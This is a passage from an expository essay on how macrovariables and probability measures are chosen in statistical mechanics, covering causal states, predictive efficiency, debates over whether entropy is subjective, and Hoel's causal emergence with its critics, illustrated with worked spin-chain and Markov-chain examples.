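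2. Keep a history. The reading y preceded by x corresponds to a smaller set, the microstates that give y now and gave x one step ago.
3. Merge all histories that lead to the same predictions. The merged groups are the causal states.
4. Compare the causal states with the present readings. Where the causal states are finer, add a variable, and where they are coarser, drop a distinction.

The causal states are always Markovian. If two histories in the same causal state are followed by the same reading, they still give the same probabilities for the rest of the future, so the present causal state and the next reading determine the next causal state.

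The light from the previous section gives a small example. It is on when all four coins match, and someone turns over the first coin at each step. The present reading divides the 16 arrangements into 2 with the light on and 14 with it off. The previous reading divides those 14 into 2 in which the light was on a step ago and will come on again, and 12 in which it never comes on. Longer histories don't improve the predictions, so there are three causal states, containing 2, 2 and 12 arrangements.

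To identify the causal state without keeping a history, the observer can add an instrument that shows whether the last three coins match. An instrument that shows whether the light was on one step ago would also work. The two instruments group the arrangements differently, but either one, combined with the light, gives the same three macrostates. Shalizi and Moore show that there are generally many such supplementary variables, and that the smallest ones all add the same amount of information. They can't guarantee that any of these variables is measurable. If none is, the observer has to keep using histories.

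### Adding and merging variables

Physicists add a variable in this way when they describe hysteresis, the dependence of a ferromagnet's state on the magnetic fields it was in before. In a simplified magnet, a field above +1 turns the magnetisation up, a field below −1 turns it down, and any field in between leaves it unchanged. When the field is zero, someone who measures only the field has to remember which threshold it last crossed to know the magnet's state, but measuring the magnetisation as well makes that history unnecessary.

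Sometimes the observer should merge readings instead. In a nematic liquid crystal, rod-shaped molecules line up along a common direction, but turning a rod end over end makes no difference. An observer who records the direction as an arrow gets one of two opposite arrows at random, so treating them as one reading loses no predictive power.

Spin glasses, which are disordered magnets, are a harder case. Their response to an oscillating field varies over sixteen orders of magnitude in frequency, and the effects of past treatment can last for geological times. The macrovariables Shalizi and Moore propose are the probabilities that the material is in each of its many long-lived arrangements. Because a single sample is in only one arrangement at a time, these probabilities describe a collection of samples, or a large sample made of nearly independent regions, so the measure is part of the macrovariable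 itself.

### In what sense the causal states are unique

Shalizi and Crutchfield had proved in *Computational Mechanics* (2001) that no grouping of histories coarser than the causal states predicts as well as they do. Let R be a grouping that is as informative about the future as the full history. The proof that R cannot be coarser takes three steps.

1. Since R is a function of the history, I(future; history) = I(future; R) + I(future; history | R).
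2. By assumption, the first two terms are equal, so the last is zero. Within each group of R, all histories therefore give the same predictions, except for a set of histories of measure zero.
3. So each group of R lies inside one causal state, apart from the same exceptions.

The statistical complexity of a grouping is its entropy, the average information needed to identify the system's group. Among the groupings that predict as well as possible, the causal states have the lowest statistical complexity, and any other with equally low complexity differs from them only on a set of measure zero.

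This exception depends on the choice of measure. If someone always lays out the coins so that the last three match, the 12 arrangements for which the light never comes on have probability zero. The light is then Markovian without adding another variable.

### A cubic centimetre of argon

Several groupings can be Markovian for the same system, so Shalizi and Moore also compare how efficiently each grouping can be predicted. They define predictive efficiency as E/C, where C is the statistical complexity and E is the information that the past gives about the future. In their example, a cubic centimetre of argon has a fixed temperature, pressure and number of atoms, so its internal energy is the only macrovariable that fluctuates. The figures are in bits, and one bit equals ln 2 of the units used so far.

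| | Internal energy, in steps of a millisecond | Microstate, in steps of a nanosecond |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical complexity, C | 33.3 | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |
| New uncertainty at each step | 4.4 | 3.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Predictive information, E | 28.9 | 3.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Predictive efficiency, E/C | 0.87 | 0.5 |

The difference in time steps favours the microstate. Shalizi and Moore estimate that the energy's efficiency would be nearly 1 with nanosecond steps, and the microstate's nearly 0 with millisecond steps. By their definition, one description emerges from another if it coarse-grains the other and has a higher predictive efficiency, so thermodynamics emerges from statistical mechanics.

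The efficiencies also depend on how precisely the observer records each quantity. Recording the energy a thousand times more finely would add about 10 bits to both the complexity and the new uncertainty but nothing to the predictive information, so the efficiency would fall to about 0.67. The microstate's efficiency of 0.5 likewise assumes limited precision. If a row of spins follows a known list of swaps, each microstate determines the next, so the microstate's efficiency is 1. No macrovariable can be more efficient than that, so nothing emerges by this definition.

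Shalizi and Moore attribute the different levels of description to the different instruments people start with. An observer needs a fluid's local densities to predict those densities, but needs less information to predict the totals. Neither description is more objective, because they answer different questions and, in their words, "Nature has no preferred questions". Shalizi's *Causal Architecture, Complexity, and Self-Organization in Time Series and Cellular Automata* similarly limits the causal states to the part of a process that is relevant to the measurements.

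### How much depends on the instrument

The procedure can lead to a macrovariable that the observer never measured. Suppose an observer of the row of 1,000 spins sees only the spin at site 1, and looks once every ten billion steps. If randomly chosen neighbours swap at each step, each reading is up with probability n/1000, where n is the number of up-spins in the row. Given n, the readings are practically independent. An observer with a long enough history can therefore work out n, and the causal states are the values of the total magnetisation. Estimating n to within about one spin requires about 90,000 readings if n is 900.

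If aligned neighbours flip together instead of swapping, the same instrument leads to the staggered magnetisation. The difference comes entirely from the dynamics.

A different instrument may give different macrostates even if the dynamics is the same. Suppose the spins swap at random and the observer sees only whether the spins at sites 1 and 2 agree. They agree 82 per cent of the time whether 900 spins are up or 100, so the observer can learn how strongly the row is magnetised but not in which direction. This observer has 501 causal states instead of 1,001.

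If the dynamics is random, causal states may not correspond to separate sets of microstates. In the three-state chain of the previous section, suppose an observer can tell state 2 from the other two but can't tell states 1 and 3 apart. One step after leaving state 2, the chain must be in state 3. If it is still outside state 2 after another step, it must be in state 1. If it is still outside after one more, it is in state 1 or state 3 with odds of 1:2. The chances of returning to state 2 at the next step are 1/8, 1/4 and 1/6 in these three cases, so they are three different causal states, and state 3 occurs in both the first and the third.

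Shalizi and Moore allow random dynamics but still treat each causal state as a region of phase space. This treatment is justified for deterministic, reversible motion, because the present microstate then determines the whole history of readings. For random motion, the treatment requires a further condition, which the total magnetisation meets because it is conserved.

### How much depends on the ensemble

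Calculating the probability of a future reading from a history requires an ensemble, which here means a probability distribution over the initial microstates. Shalizi and Moore don't assume that this distribution is one of the usual thermodynamic ensembles, or even that it is invariant.

The choice can change the causal states. The table shows the results for the observer who sees only site 1 while neighbours swap at random.

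| Ensemble of rows | Number of causal states | Statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 900 spins up | 1 | 0 |
| 900 up or 100 up, with equal probability | 2 | 0.69 |
| All 2¹⁰⁰⁰ microstates equally likely | 1,001 | 4.2 |

If every row has 900 up-spins, the history is useless and the procedure returns a single macrostate. If some rows have 100 instead, the observer can use past readings to tell which kind of row this is. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) shows that, in general, the statistical complexity of such a mixture exceeds the weighted average of its components' complexities. Here the average is 0 and the mixture's complexity is 0.69.

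*Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* calls statistical complexity an objective property of the system, yet the row, the swaps and the instrument are the same in all three cases. *Computational Mechanics* more carefully notes that statistical complexity ultimately depends on the distribution over sequences of readings.

Changing the probabilities without making any value of n impossible has less effect. If each spin is independently up with probability 0.9, the complexity falls from 4.2 to 3.7, but the 1,001 causal states stay the same. In other systems the exact probabilities matter more. An observer of the three-state chain who can tell state 1 from the rest has two causal states under the stationary measure. But if every chain starts in state 3, each number of steps before the first visit to state 1 is a separate causal state.

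Researchers who apply the method to spins often take the ensemble from physics. In *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?*, Aguilar (2026) treats the spins to the left of some point in a row as the history and those to the right as the future. Aguilar calculates their probabilities from the Boltzmann distribution, also called the canonical distribution, and notes that without an external field the magnetisation is zero both for an antiferromagnet and for a paramagnet, which has no magnetic order.

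In a simple model, the causal states distinguish spins that interact from spins that don't. If only neighbouring spins interact, predicting the spins on the right requires only the last spin on the left, so there are two causal states. Without interactions, or at infinite temperature, there is only one. But the two causal states are the same whether neighbours agree or disagree 90 per cent of the time, so we can't use this calculation to choose between total and staggered magnetisation.

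Aguilar also finds that the patterns predicted from the causal states match typical arrangements drawn from the Boltzmann distribution. This match is a useful check on the calculations, but it isn't independent evidence for the distribution, because Aguilar derived the causal states from it.

### Closing the loop with maximum entropy

In the notation of the first section, Shalizi and Moore give a rule F, which takes a measure and returns macrovariables, but no rule G that takes macrovariables and returns a measure. We can use maximum entropy as G and see which pairs of measure and macrovariables are self-consistent for the observer who reads site 1 under random swaps.

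If we start with total magnetisation and an average of 900 up-spins, G returns the measure under which each spin is independently up with probability 0.9. Every value of n has nonzero probability under this measure, so F returns total magnetisation, and the pair is self-consistent. If we start with staggered magnetisation instead, its maximum entropy measure also gives every value of n nonzero probability, so F again returns total magnetisation, which means staggered magnetisation is not self-consistent.

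Unlike the circle based on independent halves, this one doesn't collapse to a single macrostate. Even if we start with one macrostate, G returns the uniform measure and F then returns total magnetisation. But the circle doesn't determine the measure, because every average number of up-spins strictly between 0 and 1,000 gives another self-consistent pair. It also doesn't justify the choice of instrument. If the observer can see only whether two neighbours agree, F never returns the sign of the magnetisation, whichever measure we use.

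### Puzzles that remain

Shalizi and Moore list several things their definition doesn't explain, including why so many good macrovariables are extensive, meaning they add up over the parts of a system, as energy does. They suggest that sums over nearly independent parts behave predictably in large systems, which makes these sums good candidates for measurement. There may be many other sums that are not Markovian and that physicists therefore ignore.

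Shalizi's online notebook *Foundations and History of Statistical Mechanics* (2007) recommends a 1962 paper by Benoit Mandelbrot that treats extensive quantities as sufficient statistics for the corresponding intensive ones, as energy is for temperature. The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem gives a reason to expect these statistics to be sums when the parts are independent, but it doesn't determine which quantities to add up.

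Shalizi and Moore also ask why temperature is useful for almost every material, while the direction of alignment in a liquid crystal is no help with an antiferromagnet. As far as they know, nobody has an answer. They then ask why almost all good macrovariables are derivatives of thermodynamic potentials, such as the free energy, and suggest that physicists simply choose the potentials whose derivatives are good macrovariables.

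Shalizi and Moore also don't explain why we may treat a deterministic system as random. They reject maximum entropy as a justification because it selects the distribution with the least statistical dependence between variables, and whether a real system evolves towards such a distribution depends on its dynamics. They expect the answer to come from the rapid mixing of coarse-grained variables and the assumption that the world's initial conditions are "generic". But calling initial conditions generic requires a measure under which the exceptions are negligible.

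*Foundations of Physics* published *What Is a Macrostate?* in volume 55, more than two decades after Shalizi and Moore first circulated it. The paper's PhilArchive record, added in December 2024, lists no citations. In separate work on quantum systems, *Macroscopic states and operations* (Bai, Buscemi and colleagues, 2025) defines macroscopic states as those an observer can infer solely from the outcomes of macroscopic measurements. They use Bayesian retrodiction, which infers an earlier state from later results and so requires a prior as well as a choice of measurement.

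## 2008 to 2023: philosophers and physicists on whether coarse-graining is subjective

Physicists often justify coarse-graining by pointing out that nobody can measure the positions and velocities of molecules exactly. Robertson (2020), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, calls this the most common justification and cites Richard Tolman's 1938 textbook, which matched the size of Gibbs's cells to the accuracy of our measurements. If this were the right reason, a better microscope could change the entropy of a gas. Any probability measure that physicists derive from the macrostates, as they do when they maximise entropy, would also depend partly on the observer.

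### Limited accuracy and shrinking cells

Frigg objected in 2008 that a gas approaches equilibrium whatever anyone knows about it. Limited accuracy may explain why physicists divide phase space into cells, but it doesn't determine which cells they should use. Others claim that nature separates small scales from large ones, much as dark differs from bright without a sharp boundary. Frigg doubts that classical mechanics contains such a separation. Neither argument explains why Boltzmann got the wrong distribution from equal steps of energy and the right one from equal steps of position and momentum.

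Part of this puzzle concerns the measure, since energy bands also work with the right weights. As evidence for the correct distribution, Frigg mentions a derivation from symmetry that Maxwell published in 1860, which uses no cells. Maxwell assumed that the three components of a molecule's velocity, u, v and w, are independent with the same density f, and that no direction is special. Then ln f(u) + ln f(v) + ln f(w) depends only on u² + v² + w², which for a smooth f requires ln f(u) = a − bu² for constants a and b. Boltzmann's count gives the same formula when velocity boxes of equal size have equal weight. Maxwell's argument therefore supports that measure without requiring macrovariables to be chosen first, but it gives no reason to describe a gas by its energy.

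Frigg also discusses a theorem that picks out a measure without a partition. A system is ergodic if almost every trajectory spends time in each region in proportion to the region's volume. For an ergodic system, volume on the surface of constant energy is the only invariant probability measure that gives zero to every set of zero volume. The theorem relies on volume to define which sets are negligible. It also doesn't apply to the ideal gas Boltzmann used for his count, which isn't ergodic.

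We might hope to make the choice of cells harmless by shrinking them. If n molecules occupy cells of volume v, the entropy is

S = ln G + n ln v,

where G is the number of ways to assign the molecules to cells with the given number in each. Once the cells are so small that no two molecules share one, G equals n! for every distribution. A gas packed into half its box then has the same entropy as a gas spread throughout it, and both entropies fall without limit as v goes to zero. Frigg concludes from this divergence that coarse-graining is not a mere convenience that we could drop at the end of the calculation.

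### An objective answer to a chosen question

Goldstein and colleagues accept that entropy has a human ingredient but deny that it measures anyone's knowledge. They imagine a sealed room containing a battery-powered heater that may be on or off. After ten minutes the room has a low entropy S₁ if the heater was off and a higher entropy S₃ if it was on. An observer who considers both equally likely has a probability distribution spread over both cases, and its Gibbs entropy is

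(S₁ + S₃)/2 + ln 2.

In a real room S₃ exceeds S₁ by vastly more than ln 2, so this value lies well between S₁ and S₃ and is wrong whether the heater was on or off. Goldstein and colleagues also ask whether heat flowed from cold bodies to hot ones before humans existed. If it didn't, human beliefs cannot explain the direction of heat flow.

Boltzmann's entropy avoids both problems, but someone still has to choose the macrovariables. The philosopher David Wallace complained in 2019 that this makes Boltzmann's entropy subjective too. Goldstein and colleagues reply that the entropy and its increase are objective answers to a question that happens to interest people. For example, counting the spin arrangements that share the alternating row's total magnetisation gives a different number from counting those that share its staggered magnetisation, but everyone who does the same count gets the same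 number.

This reply defends the objectivity of the answer to a given question but gives no reason for choosing that question. Counting also gives every arrangement equal weight, and someone who weights them differently is asking a different question with an equally objective answer.

A dilute gas illustrates Goldstein and colleagues' claim that the exact boundaries of macrostates matter less in large systems. With many molecules, the gas's entropy approaches −∫ f ln f plus a constant, where f is the density of molecules in position and velocity. This formula no longer contains the macrostate boundaries, but it still depends on choosing f as the macroscopic description. Goldstein and colleagues say this choice suits dilute gases with weak interactions, but not gases in general.

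### Macrovariables with their own dynamics

In his 2014 talk *The Nature of the Past Hypothesis*, Wallace argued that a good coarse-graining has autonomous dynamics, meaning that we can predict the future macrostate from the present one without the discarded details. He rejected the idea that physicists simply keep the variables that interest them. Fluid dynamics describes a cubic micron of air in the corner of a lecture room, though few people care about it. Many people care about tomorrow's share prices, but they can't make useful predictions from the leading prices alone.

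Robertson uses autonomy to explain both why physicists may coarse-grain at all and why they should use one coarse-graining instead of another. They may coarse-grain because it abstracts from detail instead of idealising. An idealisation such as a frictionless plane becomes more accurate when we add friction, whereas adding the discarded details back to a coarse-grained equation would destroy the irreversible law that made it useful.

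We then choose between coarse-grainings by their autonomy. Replacing the positions of everyone in Cambridge with the population's centre of mass is pointless if we can only predict the centre's movement by following each person and averaging again. In the Game of Life, by contrast, where a simple rule turns the cells of a grid on and off, a pattern called a glider crosses the grid at a steady speed, and an observer can often predict its position without calculating what each cell does.

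Measurement accuracy provides neither justification. Robertson agrees with Jos Uffink that some partitions into observable quantities don't give a Markov process, so being able to observe a quantity isn't enough. It isn't necessary either, since physicists derive these equations without consulting any instrument's specifications.

Robertson's test for a coarse-graining compares two calculations. In one, we let a probability distribution evolve for a short time, coarse-grain it, and repeat. In the other, we let it evolve undisturbed and coarse-grain only at the end. If both give the same result, the distribution is "forwards-compatible" (Robertson takes the term from Wallace) with the coarse-graining.

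We can try this on the three-state Markov chain in the section on lumpability, with macrostates {1} and {2, 3}. Coarse-graining keeps the total probability of {2, 3} and redistributes it between states 2 and 3 in a fixed ratio. The last two columns give the chance that the chain is in state 1 after two steps.

| Ratio of state 2 to state 3 | Starting distribution | Coarse-graining at each step | Coarse-graining only at the end |
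|---|---|---|---|
| 1:2 | States 2 and 3 in the ratio 1:2 | 38.9% | 38.9% |
| 1:2 | Certainly in state 3 | 29.2% | 21.9% |
| 1:1 | States 2 and 3 equally likely | 35.5% | 47.4% |

The partition is the same in every row. The calculations agree only when the coarse-graining and the starting distribution both use the ratio 1:2, so the test applies to a partition and a measure together. Unlike maximum entropy, Robertson's criterion can reject such a combination, which makes it useful for the question of circularity.

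Robertson admits that the criterion doesn't help physicists discover good coarse-grainings and that the successful ones won't look alike. Not every distribution can meet the criterion. Robertson regards the spin echo as a case in which the distribution and the coarse-graining don't fit together, and says it is fortunate that such cases are rare.

### Why autonomy needs a measure

An argument by Goldstein and colleagues suggests how autonomy might select the macrovariables from the dynamics alone, without a measure. If the dynamics carries every microstate in macrostate A into macrostate B, then B must be at least as large as A, because the set of microstates keeps its volume as it moves, by Liouville's theorem. Entropy therefore cannot fall.

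But Wallace points out that a perfectly accurate macroscopic law would be as reversible as the microscopic laws. Reversing every molecule's velocity turns A and B into macrostates A′ and B′ without changing their volumes, and at least some microstates in B′ then move into A′. If the macroscopic law has no exceptions, every microstate in B′ must do so, so A′ is at least as large as B′. A and B therefore have the same volume, and entropy cannot rise either.

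If 100 particles expand from the left half of a box and we reverse their velocities, they return to the left half, so an irreversible macroscopic law must have exceptions. These reversed microstates make up a negligible share of the phase-space volume available to the gas, but under a measure concentrated on them, gases would normally contract. A physicist who says that a macrovariable obeys an irreversible law for nearly all microstates has therefore already used a measure.

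Robertson reports that Wallace proposes excluding the exceptions by requiring the initial distribution to be simple, meaning that we can write it down in closed form without describing it as the later state of some other distribution. But as Robertson notes, a distribution can be simple in some respect and still contain details that matter for a particular coarse-graining. For example, a distribution in which odd-numbered spins are up with probability 0.9 and even-numbered ones with probability 0.1 is about as simple as one with probability 0.9 throughout. But if the even-numbered spins flip at each step, averaging the first distribution within groups of states with equal total magnetisation discards the information that about 90% of the spins will be up at the next step. Whether a distribution is simple in the relevant way therefore depends on the macrovariables.

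### Choosing the partition first

In their 2012 book *The Road to Maxwell's Demon*, the philosophers Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker define the macrostates first and choose the probability measure second. They treat an observer as a physical system that interacts with the system it observes. Microstates that leave the observer in the same condition belong to the same macrostate, so a physical correlation determines the partition. The observer then chooses a measure that fits the frequencies with which macrostates follow one another.

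In the example of the light that is on when four coins match, the correlation between the light and the observer's eyes determines the partition into lit and unlit arrangements. Suppose someone lays out the coins afresh many times and half of the unlit layouts light up at the next step. Only two of the 14 unlit arrangements do this, so the measure must give those two half of the unlit probability, whereas a uniform measure would give them one seventh.

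This isn't circular, since the observer never uses the measure to justify the partition. But the frequencies determine only the combined probability of the two arrangements that light up, not how to divide it between them or how to weight the other twelve. A physicist who prefers equal weights within each group needs a further reason. Frequencies also come from finite samples, so many slightly different measures fit them.

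A fixed order also makes the entropy relative to an observer. If one instrument responds to total magnetisation and another to staggered magnetisation, each has its own partition, and neither partition is more correct than the other. The observer needs a partition too, because a brain or an instrument has microstates of its own, and we have to specify which of them count as the same reading. We could define that partition by the instrument's effects on something else, but then we would need a partition of that thing as well.

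### Rovelli's perspectival arrow of time

Rovelli made the more radical proposal that the arrow of time may reflect how our part of the world interacts with the rest. His reason was that almost any history of a system shows rising entropy for suitably chosen macrovariables. On this view, the arrow depends on our perspective but not on our minds, because interactions are physical facts.

Any arrangement of 1,000 spins can serve as Rovelli's ordinary microstate if the macrovariable is the number of sites that still match that arrangement. At the start all 1,000 sites match, so the entropy is 0. After 1,000 steps of swapping randomly chosen neighbours, about 650 sites match on average for a typical arrangement, and the entropy is about 640.

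One objection is that this macrovariable has no law of its own. After a further 1,000 steps, about 600 sites match on average. But suppose we prepare another row so that 650 sites, chosen at random, match the original arrangement. After 1,000 steps, only about 550 do. The two rows had the same number of matches before these 1,000 steps, so predicting the next number requires knowing how each row reached its state, and the macrovariable therefore fails Robertson's standard.

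The alternating arrangement does better, because the average excess of matches over 500 decays at a steady rate, almost regardless of how the matches are distributed. Total magnetisation also obeys an autonomous equation, because swaps conserve it. Requiring such an equation for the average therefore rules out a typical arrangement as the basis for a macrovariable, but doesn't decide between total and staggered magnetisation. This requirement is weaker than requiring the macrovariable to be Markovian, which staggered magnetisation isn't under these swaps.

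Another objection is that Rovelli moves the improbability elsewhere without removing it. For a fixed macrovariable of this kind, only two of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ microstates have zero entropy, the one that matches the reference arrangement at every site and the one that matches it at none. Likewise, only two of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible reference arrangements give a fixed microstate zero entropy. The chance of zero entropy is therefore about 2 × 10⁻³⁰¹ whether we draw the microstate or the reference arrangement uniformly at random. Someone who finds a low-entropy beginning of the universe puzzling can be equally puzzled that our interactions pick out macrovariables that make its entropy low.

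One could reply that only creatures with such interactions could form memories and ask the question. But this reply needs an account of which interactions can support a creature. It also needs to explain why ice, mixed gases and burning fuel show the same arrow of time although we describe them with different macrovariables. Goldstein and colleagues instead accept that the universe began in a macrostate of extremely low entropy, so they need to say which macrovariables define that macrostate.

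### Sharp boundaries and vague ones

After choosing the macrovariables, we still have to decide where one macrostate ends and the next begins. Ehmann (2022), in *Reducing Thermodynamics to Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics*, argues that any such boundary creates an artificial jump. If a gas has only two macrostates, "in the corner" and "spread out", then at some instant moving one molecule by a few microns takes the gas from one to the other. Finer partitions make the jumps smaller, but a finite number of macrostates cannot reproduce a temperature that changes continuously.

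Suppose we divide the arrangements of 1,000 spins into those with at least 600 up and those with fewer. The first group has an entropy of 670.4 and the second 693.1, so turning one spin down in an arrangement with exactly 600 up raises the entropy by 22.7. If we instead group arrangements by their exact number of up spins, the same change raises it by only 0.4. Moving the boundary from 600 to 601 also raises the original arrangement's entropy by 22.7, without changing any spin.

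Ehmann thinks the jumps matter mainly to philosophers who want to reduce thermodynamics to statistical mechanics. Two microstates can have slightly different thermodynamic temperatures and still belong to the same macrostate, so the macrostate doesn't determine the temperature. Practising physicists can refine the partition until the error is too small to matter. Ehmann also warns against confusing artificial boundaries with subjective ones.

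Chen responds to the same difficulty by treating Boltzmann entropy as a vague quantity. Many ways of drawing the boundaries between macrostates are acceptable, and no sharp line separates these from the unacceptable ones. Chen allows the measure to be vague too. On one reading, volume stands for a collection of measures that agree on which kinds of behaviour are typical, so physicists don't need to defend one exact distribution.

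These measures can differ substantially without making a negligible set likely. If a new measure multiplies the weight of each microstate by at most 1,000, a set with an original probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ has a new probability of at most 10⁻⁹⁷ and remains negligible. The measure that makes each spin up with probability 0.9 is too different, since it multiplies the uniform weight of the all-up row by about 10²⁵⁵. Smaller differences can matter in large systems. With 1,000 spins, between 450 and 550 up-spins is typical whether each spin is up with probability 0.50 or 0.51. With a million spins, about 500,000 are up in the first case and 510,000 in the second, and each result would be extremely improbable under the other measure.

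Allowing for vagueness thus makes a self-consistent pair easier to find in one respect, because the rules that connect partitions and measures need only return boundaries and probabilities close enough to the original ones. But blurring the boundaries does not turn one macrovariable into a different one, such as total magnetisation into staggered magnetisation.

### Relative, arbitrary or dependent on a mind

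Maxwell thought that the distinction between heat and work depends on which motions a being can control. To a creature that could direct individual molecules, no energy would seem lost as heat. Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, answer with a quantum mechanical equation for how the average energy of a system in contact with its surroundings changes. The part of the change that comes from altering the forces that define the system, for instance by moving a piston, corresponds to work. The part that comes from interaction with the surroundings corresponds to heat, and neither part is defined by what anyone finds orderly.

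Better instruments have not overturned the second law either. Experimenters can now manipulate single molecules, but nobody has built an engine that exceeds the maximum efficiency the law allows. Robertson and Prunkl think that an increase in entropy elsewhere probably offsets any local decrease these devices produce, though philosophers and physicists dispute the general proof of this.

They do accept that some thermodynamic quantities are relative to the available resources. As in Jaynes's example of the two kinds of argon, mixing two gases deprives someone of the chance to extract work only if that person can separate them. Robertson and Prunkl compare this with special relativity, where the time between two events depends on the frame of reference. Everyone can still agree on the time in a given frame, whether or not anyone is in it. Likewise, everyone can agree on the alternating row's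 entropy relative to a given macrovariable.

The comparison is limited because the entropy relative to total magnetisation doesn't determine the entropy relative to staggered magnetisation, whereas someone who knows the time and distance between two events in one frame can calculate both for any other frame. For example, the alternating row and a random row with 500 spins up have the same entropy for total magnetisation, but their entropies for staggered magnetisation differ by nearly 690.

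A quantity is relative to a choice if it has no value until we specify something else, such as a set of macrovariables. It is arbitrary if nothing about the system favours one specification over another, and it depends on a mind if its value depends on what someone knows or believes. People who call entropy subjective often fail to distinguish these claims. The work available from two gases in a living cell is relative to what the cell's membranes let through, but the membranes are not arbitrary and need no observer. Placing a boundary at 600 up-spins instead of 601 is arbitrary, but once it is placed, arithmetic determines the size of each macrostate. In the room with the heater, the observer's entropy depends on a mind, because it changes when the observer learns that the heater is on. It need not be arbitrary, since the evidence may support a particular probability.

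The circularity objection is that the choice of macrovariables is arbitrary. One person might start with total magnetisation and another with staggered magnetisation, and each might find a measure that supports that choice. The objection would apply even if their entropies did not depend on what they believe. To answer it, they need a reason why one of the choices fails, which might come from the rule by which the spins move.

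## 2013 to 2026: scores that depend on the macrovariables and the distribution together

Robertson's test applies to a partition and a measure together, but its result is only pass or fail. Since 2013, several research programmes have put both choices into a formula that gives a number. We can then change either the partition or the measure while keeping the other fixed, and see which change improves the score.

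### Effective information

In 2013 the neuroscientists Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed that a coarse description of a system can have stronger causal relationships than the detailed description beneath it. They called this causal emergence. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, explains how to measure it. An experimenter puts the system into each of its n states equally often and records the next state. The effective information is the mutual information between the two:

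EI = (1/n) Σ p(i, j) log₂ [p(i, j) / q(j)].

The sum runs over all pairs of states, p(i, j) is the probability of going from state i to state j, and q(j) is the average of p(i, j) over all starting states i. The logarithms are to base 2, so the score is in bits. The score is zero if every state leads to the same distribution of next states, and log₂ n if each state leads with certainty to a different next state.

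To score a partition, the experimenter sets the system to each macrostate equally often, choosing evenly among the microstates within it. The theory then selects the partition with the highest score.

Suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to one of those three states, each with probability 1/3, and from state 4 it stays where it is. If we start the system in each state equally often, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four, so our uncertainty about it is 2 bits. Knowing that the system started in state 1, 2 or 3 leaves log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty, and knowing that it started in state 4 leaves none. The average over the four starting states is 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

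Each of the macrostates {1, 2, 3} and {4} leads to itself with certainty. If we start in each equally often, the coarse description scores 1 bit, which is more than the fine description scores.

But the two calculations use different distributions. Starting in each microstate equally often puts the system in {1, 2, 3} three times out of four, whereas the macroscopic calculation puts it there half the time. We can work out the score for both descriptions under both distributions:

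| Probability of starting in {1, 2, 3} and in {4} | Score for the microstates | Score for the macrostates |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 and 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The scores in each row are equal. Hoel compares the microstates' score in the first row with the macrostates' score in the second, so the whole gain comes from changing the distribution.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this objection in 2017 in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, using a similar eight-state example, and called the gain a "normalization issue". The microstate determines the macrostate, so macrostates that inherit their probabilities from the microstates can never score higher than the microstates.

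In a 2016 paper, Hoel relates the gain to Shannon's channel capacity, the highest mutual information that any input distribution can achieve. The four-state system has a capacity of 1 bit, and weighting the macrostates {1, 2, 3} and {4} equally gives one input distribution that reaches it. In the notation of the first section, the theory has a rule G that takes a partition and returns a measure, giving each macrostate equal weight and dividing that weight equally among its microstates. Without that rule, no coarse description could score higher than the microstates.

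### Hoel's defence of equal weights

In *a primer on causal emergence*, Hoel replied to Aaronson that, with inherited probabilities, we would have to count the atoms in a light switch to find out how strongly the switch affects a bulb. We can see this in the four-state system by replacing states 1 to 3 with 999 states that move at random among themselves. The two macrostates behave exactly as before, but their inherited probabilities become 0.999 and 0.001, and their score falls from 0.81 to 0.011 bits. An experimenter testing a switch normally tries "up" and "down" equally often, however many microstates each contains.

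This is a good reason not to derive probabilities from a uniform distribution over microstates, but it doesn't make equal weights neutral. Equal weights put the system in states 1 to 3 half the time under the partition {1, 2, 3}, {4}, but two thirds of the time under {1, 2}, {3}, {4}, so the distribution depends on the partition we are trying to assess.

The choice between total and staggered magnetisation depends less on the weights. Suppose randomly chosen neighbours in the row of 1,000 spins swap places, and we compare the row at the start with the row after ten billion swaps.

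| Description of the row | Score with weights inherited from equally likely microstates | Score with equal weights for each state of the description |
|---|---|---|
| Microstates | 6.0 bits | 6.0 bits |
| Total magnetisation | 6.0 bits | 10.0 bits |
| Staggered magnetisation | 1.0 bit | 1.0 bit |

After so many swaps, only the number of up-spins still carries information about the initial state. The staggered magnetisation keeps one bit because the parity of its count depends on the parity of the number of up-spins. Total magnetisation scores better than staggered magnetisation under either set of weights, but the ranking reverses if aligned neighbours flip together instead of swapping. Aaronson's objection therefore applies to the claim that the macrovariable scores better than the microstates, but not to the ranking of the two macrovariables, which comes from the dynamics.

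The score also depends on the length of the time step. Over a single swap, the microstates score more than 990 bits because nearly all the spins stay where they are, while total magnetisation still scores 10 bits.

### Ambiguous interventions

In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) argue that an instruction to put a system into a macrostate is ambiguous if the microstates in that macrostate have very different effects. Hoel removes the ambiguity by averaging over the microstates with equal weights, which Eberhardt and Lee consider arbitrary.

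The three-state chain from the section on lumpability shows how this can happen. State 2 never leads to state 1, while state 3 leads there with probability 7/8, so an experimenter who sets the chain to {2, 3} will get very different results depending on which of the two states they happen to produce. With equal weights, the partition into {1} and {2, 3} scores 0.03 bits. If states 2 and 3 are weighted 1:2, which makes this partition Markovian, it scores 0.08 bits.

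| Description of the three-state chain | Effective information | Does some starting measure make it Markovian? |
|---|---|---|
| Microstates | 0.60 bits | Yes, every measure |
| {3} and {1, 2} | 0.46 bits | No |
| {1} and {2, 3} | 0.03 bits | Yes, with states 2 and 3 in the ratio 1:2 |
| {2} and {1, 3} | Less than 0.001 bits | No |

Among the partitions into two macrostates, effective information is much higher for one that is never Markovian than for the only one that can be. A macrovariable can have high effective information without being Markovian, and vice versa, because effective information measures how much the present macrostate reveals about the next one, while the Markov property requires that earlier macrostates add no information about the next one once the present one is known.

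Eberhardt and Lee also object that coarse-graining a system and then following it for several steps can give a different result from following the microstates and then coarse-graining. Robertson's test in the previous section makes the same comparison, and the partition into {1} and {2, 3} failed it with equal weights.

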